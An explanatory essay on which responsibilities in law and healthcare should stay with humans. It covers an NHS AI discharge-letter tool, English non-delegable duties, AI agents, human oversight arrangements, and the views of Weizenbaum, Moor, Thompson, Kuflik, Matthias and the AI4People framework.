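# Which responsibilities in law and healthcare should not be delegated to machines

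## Tasks, decisions and responsibilities

Delegation means giving a task or a decision to another person or to a machine. Professional work has always depended on it. Consultants, for example, leave letters to junior doctors, and solicitors leave research to trainees. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draft letters, search case law and summarise medical records, and other AI systems read scans. Many writers and lawmakers hold that some professional responsibilities must stay with people, however capable machines become. Their critics answer that a machine should do the work if it makes fewer mistakes than a person.

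Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, asked in a speech in early February 2026 which decisions humans should always make. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports his answer for the courts: "Human judges must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives." Vos was talking about decisions, but other people who object to delegation mean the work itself, or the blame when the work goes wrong. Much of the disagreement comes from using the verb "delegate" for all three.

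### One hospital letter

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge letter telling the patient and their family doctor (GP) about the diagnosis, test results, treatment and follow-up. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs hospitals in London, has used a language model to help write these letters since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of an advisory meeting held in April 2026, the software drafts the narrative of the hospital stay. Clinicians write the other parts, which are the account of medication changes, the record of what staff told the patient, and the "safety netting", or advice on what to do if things get worse. A clinician then edits and finalises the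 whole letter before anyone outside the hospital sees it.

The *task* here is writing the narrative, and the trust has handed most of it to a machine. The *decision*, which remains with the clinician, is whether the text is a true and sufficient account of the stay and may be sent. *Responsibility* is the duty to see that the letter is done properly and to answer for it if it is not, and the minutes make clear that clinicians keep it in full. Suppose the draft leaves out an abnormal blood test, the doctor signs it, and the GP never repeats the test. If the patient sues, the claim will probably be against the trust, even though the software made the omission and the doctor approved the letter.

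Tasks are harder to separate from decisions in practice. Summarising notes involves deciding what to include, and a doctor who reads the draft without checking the notes sees only what the software kept. This may be why the trust left medication changes to its clinicians.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* describes how researchers built a similar tool on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and tested it on 1,294 real hospital stays. Half got an AI draft and half kept the summary a clinician had originally written. Twelve doctors, who did not know which summaries were AI drafts, would have approved 92% of the AI drafts with only minor changes, against 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also found fewer potentially harmful errors and omissions in the AI drafts, though some contained incorrect information. This is good evidence for delegating the task.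 It also slightly weakens the case for keeping the decision with a doctor on grounds of accuracy alone, since no clinician had corrected the drafts before they were rated. However, the doctors rated only the documents and did not follow what happened to patients. Even a very high approval rate would not determine who should be responsible for the summaries that are wrong.

The word "responsible" also causes confusion because it has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his distinctions to computers. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Role responsibility covers the duties of a position, liability responsibility concerns who must pay or be punished, and capacity responsibility is the ability to understand a norm and act on it. In the case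 of the missing blood test, the software is partly responsible in the causal sense, the doctor has role responsibility, and the trust is likely to be liable. A person who blames the AI for the mistake can therefore be right in the causal sense but wrong in the others.

### The duty that stays behind

Long before AI, lawyers distinguished between doing a task and being responsible for it. They did so in tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim damages. A *non-delegable duty* is a legal duty whose holder may have others do the work but stays liable if they do it badly. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), also reported as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*.

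On 5 July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon, Essex, and suffered a serious brain injury through lack of oxygen. The council ran the school, but an independent contractor supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. Under English law an employer is liable for the negligence of its employees (*vicarious liability*), but usually not for that of an independent contractor. The girl's lawyers therefore argued that the council owed her a duty of its own, not only to be careful itself but also to make sure that whoever taught her was careful.

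The court agreed that such a duty could exist. Lord Sumption wrote that the work needed to perform it is usually delegable, but "the duty itself remains the defendant's". Leaving aside older cases about hazards and highways, the judgment gives five features of the situations in which the duty arises:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child, or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
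2. A relationship that existed before the accident places the claimant in the defendant's care, and implies a positive duty to protect the claimant from harm.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work personally, through employees or through outsiders.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of that duty, together with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
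5. The delegate was negligent in that very function, and not in some side matter.

Lord Sumption wanted to keep the exception narrow. A school is not responsible for a zoo its pupils visit, and a hospital was not responsible for an outside laboratory that analysed a sample from someone who was not its patient. Where the duty does apply, a hospital or school does not discharge it simply by choosing people who seem competent, as Lady Hale wrote in agreeing with him.

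In the High Court's *Woodland v Maxwell & Ors* (2015), Mr Justice Blake found both the teacher and the lifeguard negligent. He held that the council was also in breach of its duty, although it had played no part in providing the lessons. The council tried to recover the full amount it owed from the lifeguard, who had insurance, but the judge allowed it only one third. The teacher carried the prime responsibility for the accident but had no insurance for it. Because of its duty, the council rather than the girl bore the risk that a delegate could not pay.

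The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Its legal statement on AI harms, published on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), addresses whether the same reasoning holds when the delegate is a machine. The statement does not bind the courts. As the barrister Anirudh Mandagere summarises it in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a tort. However, an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming a defect on the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has undertaken to give. The trust may then seek a contribution from the developer,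 much as the council did from the lifeguard. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the taskforce's consultation draft had not discussed non-delegable duties.

This protection is limited because the fifth feature still requires someone to have been negligent. Another law firm, Clyde & Co, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), considers a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI tool and got a wrong answer that harmed the patient. The defence will argue that there was no breach, and the patient may have to pursue the developer instead, under a 1987 product liability statute whose definition of a "product" fits pure software badly. A non-delegable duty prevents liability from being passed down a chain of contractors, but it does much less for a patient harmed without anyone's carelessness, a situation close to what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

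### Two meanings of "should not be delegated"

Saying that a responsibility "should not be delegated" to a machine can mean that a machine must not perform the task, or that a person or institution must answer for the task regardless of who or what performs it. Vos's remark about judges uses the first meaning. *Woodland* concerns only the second, and the court assumed that schools would continue to buy swimming lessons from outside providers.

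A hospital could satisfy the demand for answerability without any doctor reading the discharge letters, so long as it paid for the errors, but that would not satisfy a prohibition on delegating the task. The two demands can also conflict. According to the taskforce's statement, a radiologist who declines to use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours may face criticism, and a solicitor may be negligent for failing to advise a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents. Holding professionals to account for results gives them a reason to use whatever produces the best results, which will sometimes be a machine. An argument for one demand therefore does not by itself support the other.

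### What an AI agent adds

The discharge tool produces a text and waits. An *AI agent* is a software system built on an AI model that plans steps, uses tools and acts towards a goal with limited supervision. A chatbot that answers one question stops after answering, while an agent works in a loop, which *AI Agent Systems* (2026) breaks down into observing the surroundings, planning, calling tools, updating a memory and verifying the outcome. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example from finance, where a language model can provide information on investment strategies and an agent can execute the trades.

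*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, sets four conditions for inclusion. The system must do most of its work without continuous input from the user. It must break a broad goal into steps, in practice by making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change things in its environment, which requires write access to a computer, and it must cope with vague instructions. The NHS tool, as the minutes describe it, would not qualify. A tool that did qualify, if told to arrange a patient's discharge, might read the notes, write the letter, send it to the GP, order the medicines and book a clinic appointment, settling dozens of small matters that nobody had listed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users who give an agent a task also give it considerable authority over how the task is done. The process would no longer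 include the doctor's signature, the point at which a person now takes the decision, unless someone deliberately added it.

The word "agent" is confusing here because in law it already means someone who has agreed to act for another, the principal, and software cannot agree to anything. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, accept this but still find the law of principals useful. They argue that under US law, people who deploy an agent may be liable for selecting it negligently or failing to supervise it. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, also gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, but suggests that responsibility could extend to the agent where tracing a decision to any human becomes impractical. The law might treat the agent first as an artefact, then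 as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. The taskforce's drafters also compare AI to a child, but their conclusion is more conservative. They reason that because a child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation, an AI system's autonomy need not break it either.

### Approving, supervising, correcting

A person can approve each of a machine's steps before it takes effect, supervise the machine while it runs and stop it if necessary, or correct its errors afterwards.

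The London hospital relies on approval for its letters. Approval gives the person the most control but takes the most time, and its value depends on whether the person really reads what they approve. At the April meeting, a member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, a health data watchdog, worried that clinicians would check less as they grew used to the tool. The programme team replied that it would audit a sample of letters and add controls where review times or editing habits looked unsafe. The British Medical Association had already told Digital Health News that it remained concerned about the speed of the rollout, despite an assurance that human sign-off would be the final step. Its concern was reasonable, because sign-off can decay into *nominal review*, which exists on paper but rarely changes the outcome.

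Supervision suits work that runs too fast or too long for anyone to approve it piece by piece. The philosopher John Ladd, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thought computers were better than people at rapid, accurate processing over long unbroken periods, while people were better where surprises are likely. He concluded that people must keep the ability to step in and take back control where an error could be disastrous. The AI4People framework of Luciano Floridi and colleagues includes a similar idea in its *decide-to-delegate* rule. Being able to stop the machine is of little use if the person supervising it notices a problem too late. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of "span of control" from management theory, and think it crucial to establish how many agents one human expert can oversee without excessive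 fatigue or too many errors.

Correcting errors afterwards leaves the machine the most freedom, but it works only if people can find the errors and undo them. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how one delegates it. In their example, drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not. The hospital's letters involve both kinds of step. Staff can send a GP a corrected letter the next day, but they cannot recall a dose the patient has already taken.

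An organisation can combine these arrangements, as the hospital does by having clinicians approve every letter and also auditing letters after discharge. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguished overriding a computer case by case from overriding it through periodic reviews, and looked to how patients deal with doctors for guidance on balancing the two. Neither the choice of arrangement nor combining them changes who is liable in the first place. The trust owes its patients the same duty whether its doctors read every letter or one in a hundred, though a court may well ask whether reading one in a hundred was careful enough.

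### Why law and healthcare

Law and healthcare come up repeatedly in discussions of the principle, partly because of the harm that mistakes in these fields can do. People can lose their health, home or liberty, often permanently, because of a bad diagnosis or a missed legal argument.

The people affected also cannot judge the work. A patient cannot know that a letter omits a result, and few clients could tell whether a fluent legal argument is sound. Lord Sumption observed that parents likewise generally know nothing about the competence of the people to whom a school delegates, whereas the school can find out. Patients and clients need someone who is able and obliged to check the work.

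Licensing makes doctors and lawyers answerable for their work. They must qualify before they practise, and their regulators can stop them from practising. Under the *Bolam* test, English courts consider whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the professional did. The taskforce expects courts to use this test for AI as well. According to Mandagere, a lawyer may fall short by not understanding an AI tool or by passing on its output unreviewed, and telling the client about the AI does not excuse careless use.

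These features support different rules. Irreversible harm is a reason to have a person approve the work beforehand instead of correcting it later. The client's ignorance is a reason to make a qualified person responsible for the work, but not necessarily to have that person do it. Licensing gives a regulator someone to discipline, but it also gives the profession a financial interest in what may be delegated to machines.

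## The dispute over decisions computers should never make

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about which decisions to keep from machines decades before machines could draft medical letters competently. The argument grew out of ELIZA, a chatbot written in the mid-1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ELIZA imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a client's own words back into questions. It looked for keywords and applied a rule to each, so that "I am" followed by any phrase became "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase. Weizenbaum thought of it as a gimmick, but when his secretary tried it, she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer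 Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports that the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted ELIZA's potential for therapy, and that the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths offering sessions with a computer for a few dollars each.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum responded with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can be made to, and he named judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. He allowed that a computer might sometimes get such a decision right, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and his program ELIZA, quotes the passage at length.

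Weizenbaum argued that in some human matters a computer's intelligence will always be alien to ours, however great it becomes. People learn about human affairs by growing up and living as humans, and a computer's experience of the world must be different. He was not claiming that computers are too stupid, and in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) he pointed out that his book sets no upper limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain.

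Weizenbaum also opposed therapy by machine because of its effect on the patient. Lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, he remarked, and the question is what harm the cure does. He compared therapy with surgery, in which the surgeon has to keep a psychological distance while cutting but should still see the patient as a whole person. Nobody, he argued, should lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He feared that therapy by computer would do so, and that the resulting image of human beings would damage the wider culture too.

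Joseph Weizenbaum raised a third worry in 1972, when he wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says". If nobody is responsible for a decision, the person it affects has nobody to argue with and no theory to dispute.

Some of these arguments could fail while others hold. Weizenbaum also wrote that since we do not "now" have ways of making computers wise, we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, but the objection about alien origins still would. The objection to machine therapy is largely a prediction about what happens to patients, and researchers can test at least part of it, as they have begun to do with therapy chatbots.

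### The hostile reviews

John McCarthy, who helped organise the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, called the book "moralistic and incoherent". Smithsonian magazine quotes him as saying that using programs as psychotherapists, as Colby proposed, "would be moral if it would cure people". Weizenbaum answered that he could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word.

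That answer comes close to settling the dispute by definition. Suppose a patient uses a therapy program and then sleeps again, goes back to work and gets along with her family. McCarthy would count her as cured. To disagree, Weizenbaum has to say what is missing. His best candidate is that she has come to think of herself as an object, but she may deny this.

McCarthy also asked, in effect, who would apply the principle. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of their own identity have no need to ask how they ought to act. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum said he had meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts to settle moral questions for them. Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, made the same point as McCarthy more gently, arguing that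 we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so we are not necessarily safer for knowing that he consulted it. This is a serious gap in the book for anyone who has to write a rule for hospitals or courts, because a regulator cannot enforce individual conscience.

Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, did more than McCarthy to turn the book into something one could assess. He reduced it to three steps:

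1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

He doubted the first step most, because people sometimes want anonymity, as in voting. He also warned that, pushed to an extreme, the argument would rank the worst human decision maker above the best possible program. The third step also does not follow from the second. A duty solicitor who meets a client ten minutes before a hearing does not fully understand that client's problems either, but few people would conclude that the solicitor wrongs the client by acting.

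Buchanan instead wanted programs that can show their reasoning and a competent person in charge who understands the basis of the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He was not neutral, since he was helping to build such programs. Neither was the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, his collaborator on one of them, who sent a review of the book to *The New York Times*. Lederberg (1976) dismissed much of the book as repeated assertions of personal faith but found one point persuasive. He thought compassion and judgment draw on a knowledge of the world that comes only from a lifetime of having been human and having shared love. He added that we should make equally sure that the humans we trust for ethical leadership qualify on the same grounds, which Weizenbaum's supporters tend to leave out.

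### Moor's reply

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), by the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor, begins by asking whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, which a coin can do. In a broad sense, it includes investigating and weighing the options. Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program already did this. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it gained experience, until it beat a champion. One objection is that people make the decisions and only use computers to do it. Moor replied that the power to decide differs from the ability to decide. Voters give a president the power to make certain decisions, but the president still makes them. People can likewise give a computer the power to make decisions, and they hand over control when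 they do.

His second step is to treat a computer's competence at a given intellectual task as an empirical question. For most tasks in 1979, nobody knew whether computers would ever match people. He thought the enthusiasts had no grounds for their forecasts of general intelligence, and the critics had none for their certainty that machines would never do certain things.

What counts as evidence depends on the decision. Some decisions have clear standards. A tipster who keeps picking winning horses need not explain how, because each horse either wins or does not. Other decisions, such as a professor's grading, have fuzzy standards. Nobody can draw up a record of right and wrong grades, so one has to look at the reasons given for each. Moor's example of a machine working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program Buchanan had worked on that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections.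 It used more than 200 rules and could explain which of them had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75% of its recommendations. They could not simply count the rest as errors, because they disagreed with one another about some treatments.

Moor then argued, against Weizenbaum, that an outsider lacks information, which is different from lacking competence. A visiting doctor may know more medicine than anyone in the community, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be competent to treat one. He also found the phrase about unacceptable "bases" ambiguous. If it refers to the machine's internal workings, we routinely judge other people competent without knowing theirs. If it refers to the reasons the machine can give, a computer might one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. That may never happen, but Weizenbaum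 had not shown that it was impossible.

Moor's reply works well against the claim that machines must judge badly, but it is weaker where he relies on the reasons a machine gives. MYCIN's explanations were trustworthy because they reported the rules that had produced its advice. A system that reaches a conclusion one way and composes its justification another way could pass Moor's test with excellent reasons that had no influence on the result. Human judges can do this too, which is one reason for having appeals.

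It also leaves part of Weizenbaum's argument unanswered, since he had already granted that a machine's decisions might be correct. Several writers on courts think a litigant is owed a human judge, and someone who holds that view will not abandon it because a machine's judgments are better reasoned.

### Three rules that fail

Moor also thinks that whether a computer should make a decision depends on our values as well as its competence. He considers three rules that sound sensible and rejects each.

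One proposed rule would keep computers from making any decision that people want to make themselves. James Moor saw its appeal, since a computer that decided which shoe to put on first would make life worse however well it chose. But he argued that if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, doctors' or patients' wish to decide for themselves could not outweigh that benefit. A second rule would keep computers from making decisions that people make more competently. Moor objected that some work is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions than to make people do it.

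He thought the last rule, that people must always be able to override the machine, was the most reasonable of the three. As a counterexample, he imagined a world in which computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and the accident rate soars whenever passengers take over. In that world, the moral argument favours removing the override. The counterexample matters because many current rules on AI in professional work rest on some version of this maxim. But it depends on there being thousands of similar decisions, an outcome everybody agrees is bad, and statistics showing that human intervention makes things worse. A hospital may be able to gather such statistics for some of its work, but a family court deciding where a child should live would struggle to say what they should count.

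The only exception to Moor's own rule is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by these standards, including the decision to use a computer, so if a machine changed them, we would have nothing left to check it against. Moor thought the exception was small, because people rarely revise their basic values.

Deborah Johnson, a computer ethicist at the University of Virginia, disputes Moor's conclusion in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025). She suggests that computers cannot be kept from choosing values, because of what values are and how they are intertwined with computer decision making. If so, the set of decisions Moor wanted to keep from computers may be much larger than he supposed. For example, a cancer screening program that flags suspicious scans can miss fewer tumours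 if it raises more false alarms. Any choice of threshold sets a priority among basic values, because it weighs the harm of a late diagnosis against the harm of needless biopsies and fear.

Moor could answer that doctors should choose the threshold and leave the computer to apply it. This works well for a single number, but less well for a program that summarises a patient's history, because training produces thousands of small choices about what matters that nobody wrote down as priorities. Depending on whether these choices count as priorities, the exception either covers most professional work or protects very little. A more workable reading is that people should set the priorities they can state and keep checking the program's results for those they cannot.

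Moor foresaw that people might blame a computer for their own decisions. For example, a company might announce that the computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. As a remedy, he proposed that people have a continuing responsibility to ask what exactly the computer is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why using the computer serves our goals better than using a person. He expected people to face economic pressure not to ask these questions.

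### Systems nobody can test

Moor assumed that one can collect the evidence, but Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that this is impossible for an important class of systems. *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Thompson, 1985) starts from licensing, in which society trains people, examines them and empowers them to act before they make unsupervised decisions that seriously affect others. Thompson asks what the equivalent would be for a machine, and concludes that no autonomous system built for a specialised and consequential task should ever receive such a licence.

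He first argues that field trials are impossible where a failure would be intolerable or the situation almost never arises. The clearest example is a system that launches nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Such a system can be tested in simulation, but a simulation includes only the features of the world that its designers thought relevant, and the same designers' assumptions shaped the system. It can therefore show that the machine meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. In 1960 an American early-warning system was performing to specification when it reported an attack after its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon.

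A thermostat avoids this problem because temperature is obviously almost the only factor relevant to its task. In more complicated work, somebody can always ask "But what if...?" and name a factor the specification omits. People cope because they can take normally irrelevant factors into account. A machine would therefore need general intelligence to do such work safely. This leads to a paradox, because the ability to cope with the unexpected is, almost by definition, something no test can reliably measure. Thompson noticed that we do not test doctors or judges for this ability but assume they have it because they are human.

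The argument is strongest for rare disasters and weakest for routine work. Researchers were able to test AI discharge summaries on more than a thousand real hospital stays because a bad draft seen only by researchers harms nobody. A tool that reads scans is used on so many patients that unexpected failures can show up, though even a large trial may include few of the unusual patients for whom it fails. Thompson accepted automation of the electricity grid, despite the great blackout of 1965, because a failure would probably kill few people. This makes "never" a judgment about risk, as he acknowledged in a footnote saying that the level of risk to tolerate is a moral and political decision.

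He did not think putting a person in charge would solve the problem. If the person merely pushes a button in response to a light, "no useful supervision has been accomplished". He was describing nominal review some forty years before hospitals began asking doctors to approve AI drafts.

### Transfer or abdication

In *Computers in control*, Arthur Kuflik (1999) asks when handing authority to a machine, even one that passes every test, is a rational transfer and when it is an abdication of one's own autonomy. He separates two objections. The first concerns reliability. Because humans are fallible, there is a limit to how far they can improve on themselves with complicated devices of their own design. The second applies even if the machine is more reliable. People should do some things for themselves, such as choosing a present for a friend or doing the daily crossword, even if a machine would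 choose a better present or solve the puzzle faster.

Kuflik concludes that there is some limit to how much of our lives anyone or anything else can appropriately live for us. The second complaint therefore applies to human experts as much as to computers, since hiring a person to solve the crossword would spoil it just as thoroughly.

This complaint is hard to apply to the professions, because professionals do things on other people's behalf, such as writing a patient's discharge letter. It has more force when the work consists partly of one person attending to another, since Kuflik also holds that a meaningful life requires people to connect with others and respond to them. Breaking the news of a terminal illness is plausibly work of this kind, unlike translating the accompanying leaflet. The complaint also applies to patients and clients. Someone deciding whether to accept a risky operation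 may want all the help a machine can give and still be wrong to let it choose.

### Harm without anyone to blame

Weizenbaum's worry that nobody is responsible for the machine's decision has grown into a large debate. The standard statement of the problem is *The responsibility gap* by Andreas Matthias (2004). Traditionally, we hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this no longer works for machines that learn, because the people who make and run them are in principle no longer able to predict their behaviour, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not foresee. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

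The argument is weakest where it infers that nobody is responsible for an error because nobody could have predicted it. A hospital that installs a learning system knows the system will sometimes err in unforeseen ways, and it chooses to expose its patients to that risk. It can fairly be held responsible for that choice, even if it could not have foreseen the particular error. This reply is strongest against an institution that took little care, and much weaker against one that tested the system thoroughly, warned its staff, monitored the results and still harmed someone. Moor's continuing duty to ask questions does not help to hold the careful institution responsible either, because it fulfilled that duty.

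The law can still make somebody pay, by imposing liability without fault or requiring insurance, but compensation is only part of what people want after an injury. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) split Matthias's responsibility gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, accountability to the public, and the active responsibility for preventing harm that falls on those who build and run the systems. An insurance payment closes none of these gaps, and the injured patient may still have nobody who can explain what happened.

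The philosopher John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome such gaps in responsibility, which most writers want to close. In a tragic choice, serious moral claims conflict and every option wrongs or fails somebody. People cope by pretending the choice was not tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt. Delegating it to a machine could spare everyone that burden, provided we accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

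If two patients have equal claims to the last intensive care bed, it is hard to see what anyone gains from a doctor's years of guilt, and letting a machine choose might be kinder to the staff. But the shortage may result from a budget that somebody approved rather than from tragic circumstances, and leaving the choice to a machine makes that person's role easier to overlook. Danaher's proposal is also at odds with Moor's exception. A choice is tragic when basic values conflict and nothing ranks them, and ranking basic values is the one thing Moor wanted to keep from computers. The two could perhaps be reconciled if people openly chose the procedure in advance, even a lottery, and the machine only carried it out. But those people would then be answerable for the procedure, and much of the responsibility gap would close.

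### Five questions

These arguments yield five questions to ask whenever someone proposes to hand professional work to a machine.

1. Can anyone show that the machine is competent? Where outcomes come to light, a record of them is the best evidence. Where they do not, one has to examine its reasons, and find out whether they had anything to do with the result.
2. Who answers for errors? The person who pays, the person who explains and the person who can prevent a repetition may all be different, and any of the three may be missing.
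3. Is human participation part of what the patient, client or litigant is owed? If they would still have a complaint after a correct result, then improving the machine will not meet it.
4. Can somebody reverse the decision before it does lasting harm? A right to override or appeal is worth little after a deportation or an amputation. It can also do damage, as in Moor's cars, if the people who use it are usually wrong.
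5. What is lost by keeping the machine out? The fair comparison is with the service people would actually get without it, which may be a tired professional, a six-month wait or nothing at all.

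## The AI4People framework of Floridi and colleagues

Weizenbaum wanted to keep certain decisions from computers permanently, while Moor wanted to judge each case on the machine's competence and on human values. Neither explained who should decide for a hospital or a court. In 2018 AI4People, a committee of experts in Europe, proposed a rule about who decides, and some writers now cite its paper as authority for the view that certain responsibilities must stay with people.

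The European institute Atomium-EISMD launched the AI4People project in February 2018. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford who now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, chaired its committee. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) set out five ethical principles and 20 recommendations, most of them for European and national policymakers. The thirteen authors included philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, and some of the thirteen worked for IBM, the internet company Naver and the trade body Digital Europe. Floridi reprinted the paper in a collection he edited in 2021.

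### From 47 principles to five

The authors thought the world had enough lists of principles, so they combined six existing ones:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in January 2017 held under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which followed a forum in November 2017
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a treatise that the engineers' association IEEE published in December 2017
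- a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, from March 2018
- five principles for an AI code, from a House of Lords committee report of April 2018
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups.

Together, the six documents contain 47 principles. Floridi and colleagues compared them with the four principles commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). Most of the 47 fitted these four. All six documents also included, in some form, a demand to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them. The four principles did not cover this demand, so Floridi and colleagues added a fifth, *explicability*. It requires an answer to how the system works and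 who is responsible for the way it works.

Floridi and colleagues found the overlap between the six sets reassuring. It is somewhat less reassuring because all six came from bodies based in Europe or North America, mostly within about fifteen months, so their agreement may reflect a shared outlook as much as sound principles.

Combining the lists also hid a disagreement about delegation. The Asilomar principles let people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The House of Lords committee wanted to limit that choice by prohibiting AI from ever having the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings. Floridi and colleagues treated both as versions of autonomy, called the Lords' version narrower, and based their own rule on choice.

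### The power to decide who decides

In medicine, autonomy is the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment, and patients usually lose it against their will, for example when they are too ill to make decisions. Floridi and colleagues point out that people willingly give up some of their decisions to AI. Respecting autonomy therefore means balancing the decisions people keep with those they hand over, rather than refusing to delegate.

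Floridi and colleagues call their rule for delegating decisions to machines "meta-autonomy", or *decide-to-delegate*. People should always keep the power "to decide which decisions to take". They may cede a decision where "overriding reasons, such as efficacy" outweigh the loss of control. Any delegation should remain "overridable in principle", so that people can take the decision back.

Suppose a hospital wants software to sort referrals from family doctors into urgent and routine. The decide-to-delegate rule allows this if the software sorts better than the staff and the hospital can take the work back. People must keep the decision about who sorts, but the rule does not require a doctor to read each referral. As written, it would permit the same arrangement for sentencing or surgery.

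How much protection this gives depends on what "overridable" means. The framework's example is a pilot who turns off the automatic pilot and regains full control of the plane, which suggests that somebody should be able to step in during a particular flight. But "in principle" could also mean only that an institution can end the whole arrangement later. Moor's world of safe computer-driven cars would satisfy only this weaker reading, since society could bring back human driving but passengers could not take over. In the hospital, it would be enough under the weaker reading that managers could cancel the contract next year. The stronger reading would require that a doctor could move a patient up the list tonight.

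Elsewhere, Floridi and colleagues are more cautious, warning that people may hand over "important tasks and above all decisions" that should stay at least partly under human supervision, and may then be unable to monitor the systems or correct the harm they do. They also warn that fear, ignorance or overreaction may lead a society to underuse AI, and they count the benefits it misses as a loss. They think giving a decision to a machine does not always take it away from people, because well-designed AI can increase what people are able to do.

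In Recommendation 2, Floridi and colleagues ask policymakers to assess "which tasks and decision-making functionalities should *not* be delegated to AI systems", but they do not say which tasks should stay with people. The assessment should use participatory methods, take account of existing law, and draw on a continuing dialogue between government, industry and civil society. In another recommendation, they suggest opinion polls, focus groups and simulated ethical dilemmas, and ask that the public help write the resulting rules.

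There is a good case for leaving the question open, because a committee cannot work out from five principles whether parents would accept a custody ruling from a machine. However, participation works less well where the people affected are few or unpopular. Most voters, for example, do not expect to need parole and might happily leave parole decisions to an algorithm.

The European Union has since answered part of the question through legislation. In a symposium on Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on the website Syndicate, Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge say that the discussions AI4People started strongly influenced the European approach. Lütge was one of the framework's thirteen authors, so he was partly assessing his own work. The EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and imposes requirements on "high-risk" uses. Kriebitz and Lütge argue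 that the EU relied largely on fundamental rights to identify these, because ethical writing about AI often did not specify what fairness or harm meant in a given setting. Floridi replied that ethics and rights reinforce each other.

### What later writers made of the paper

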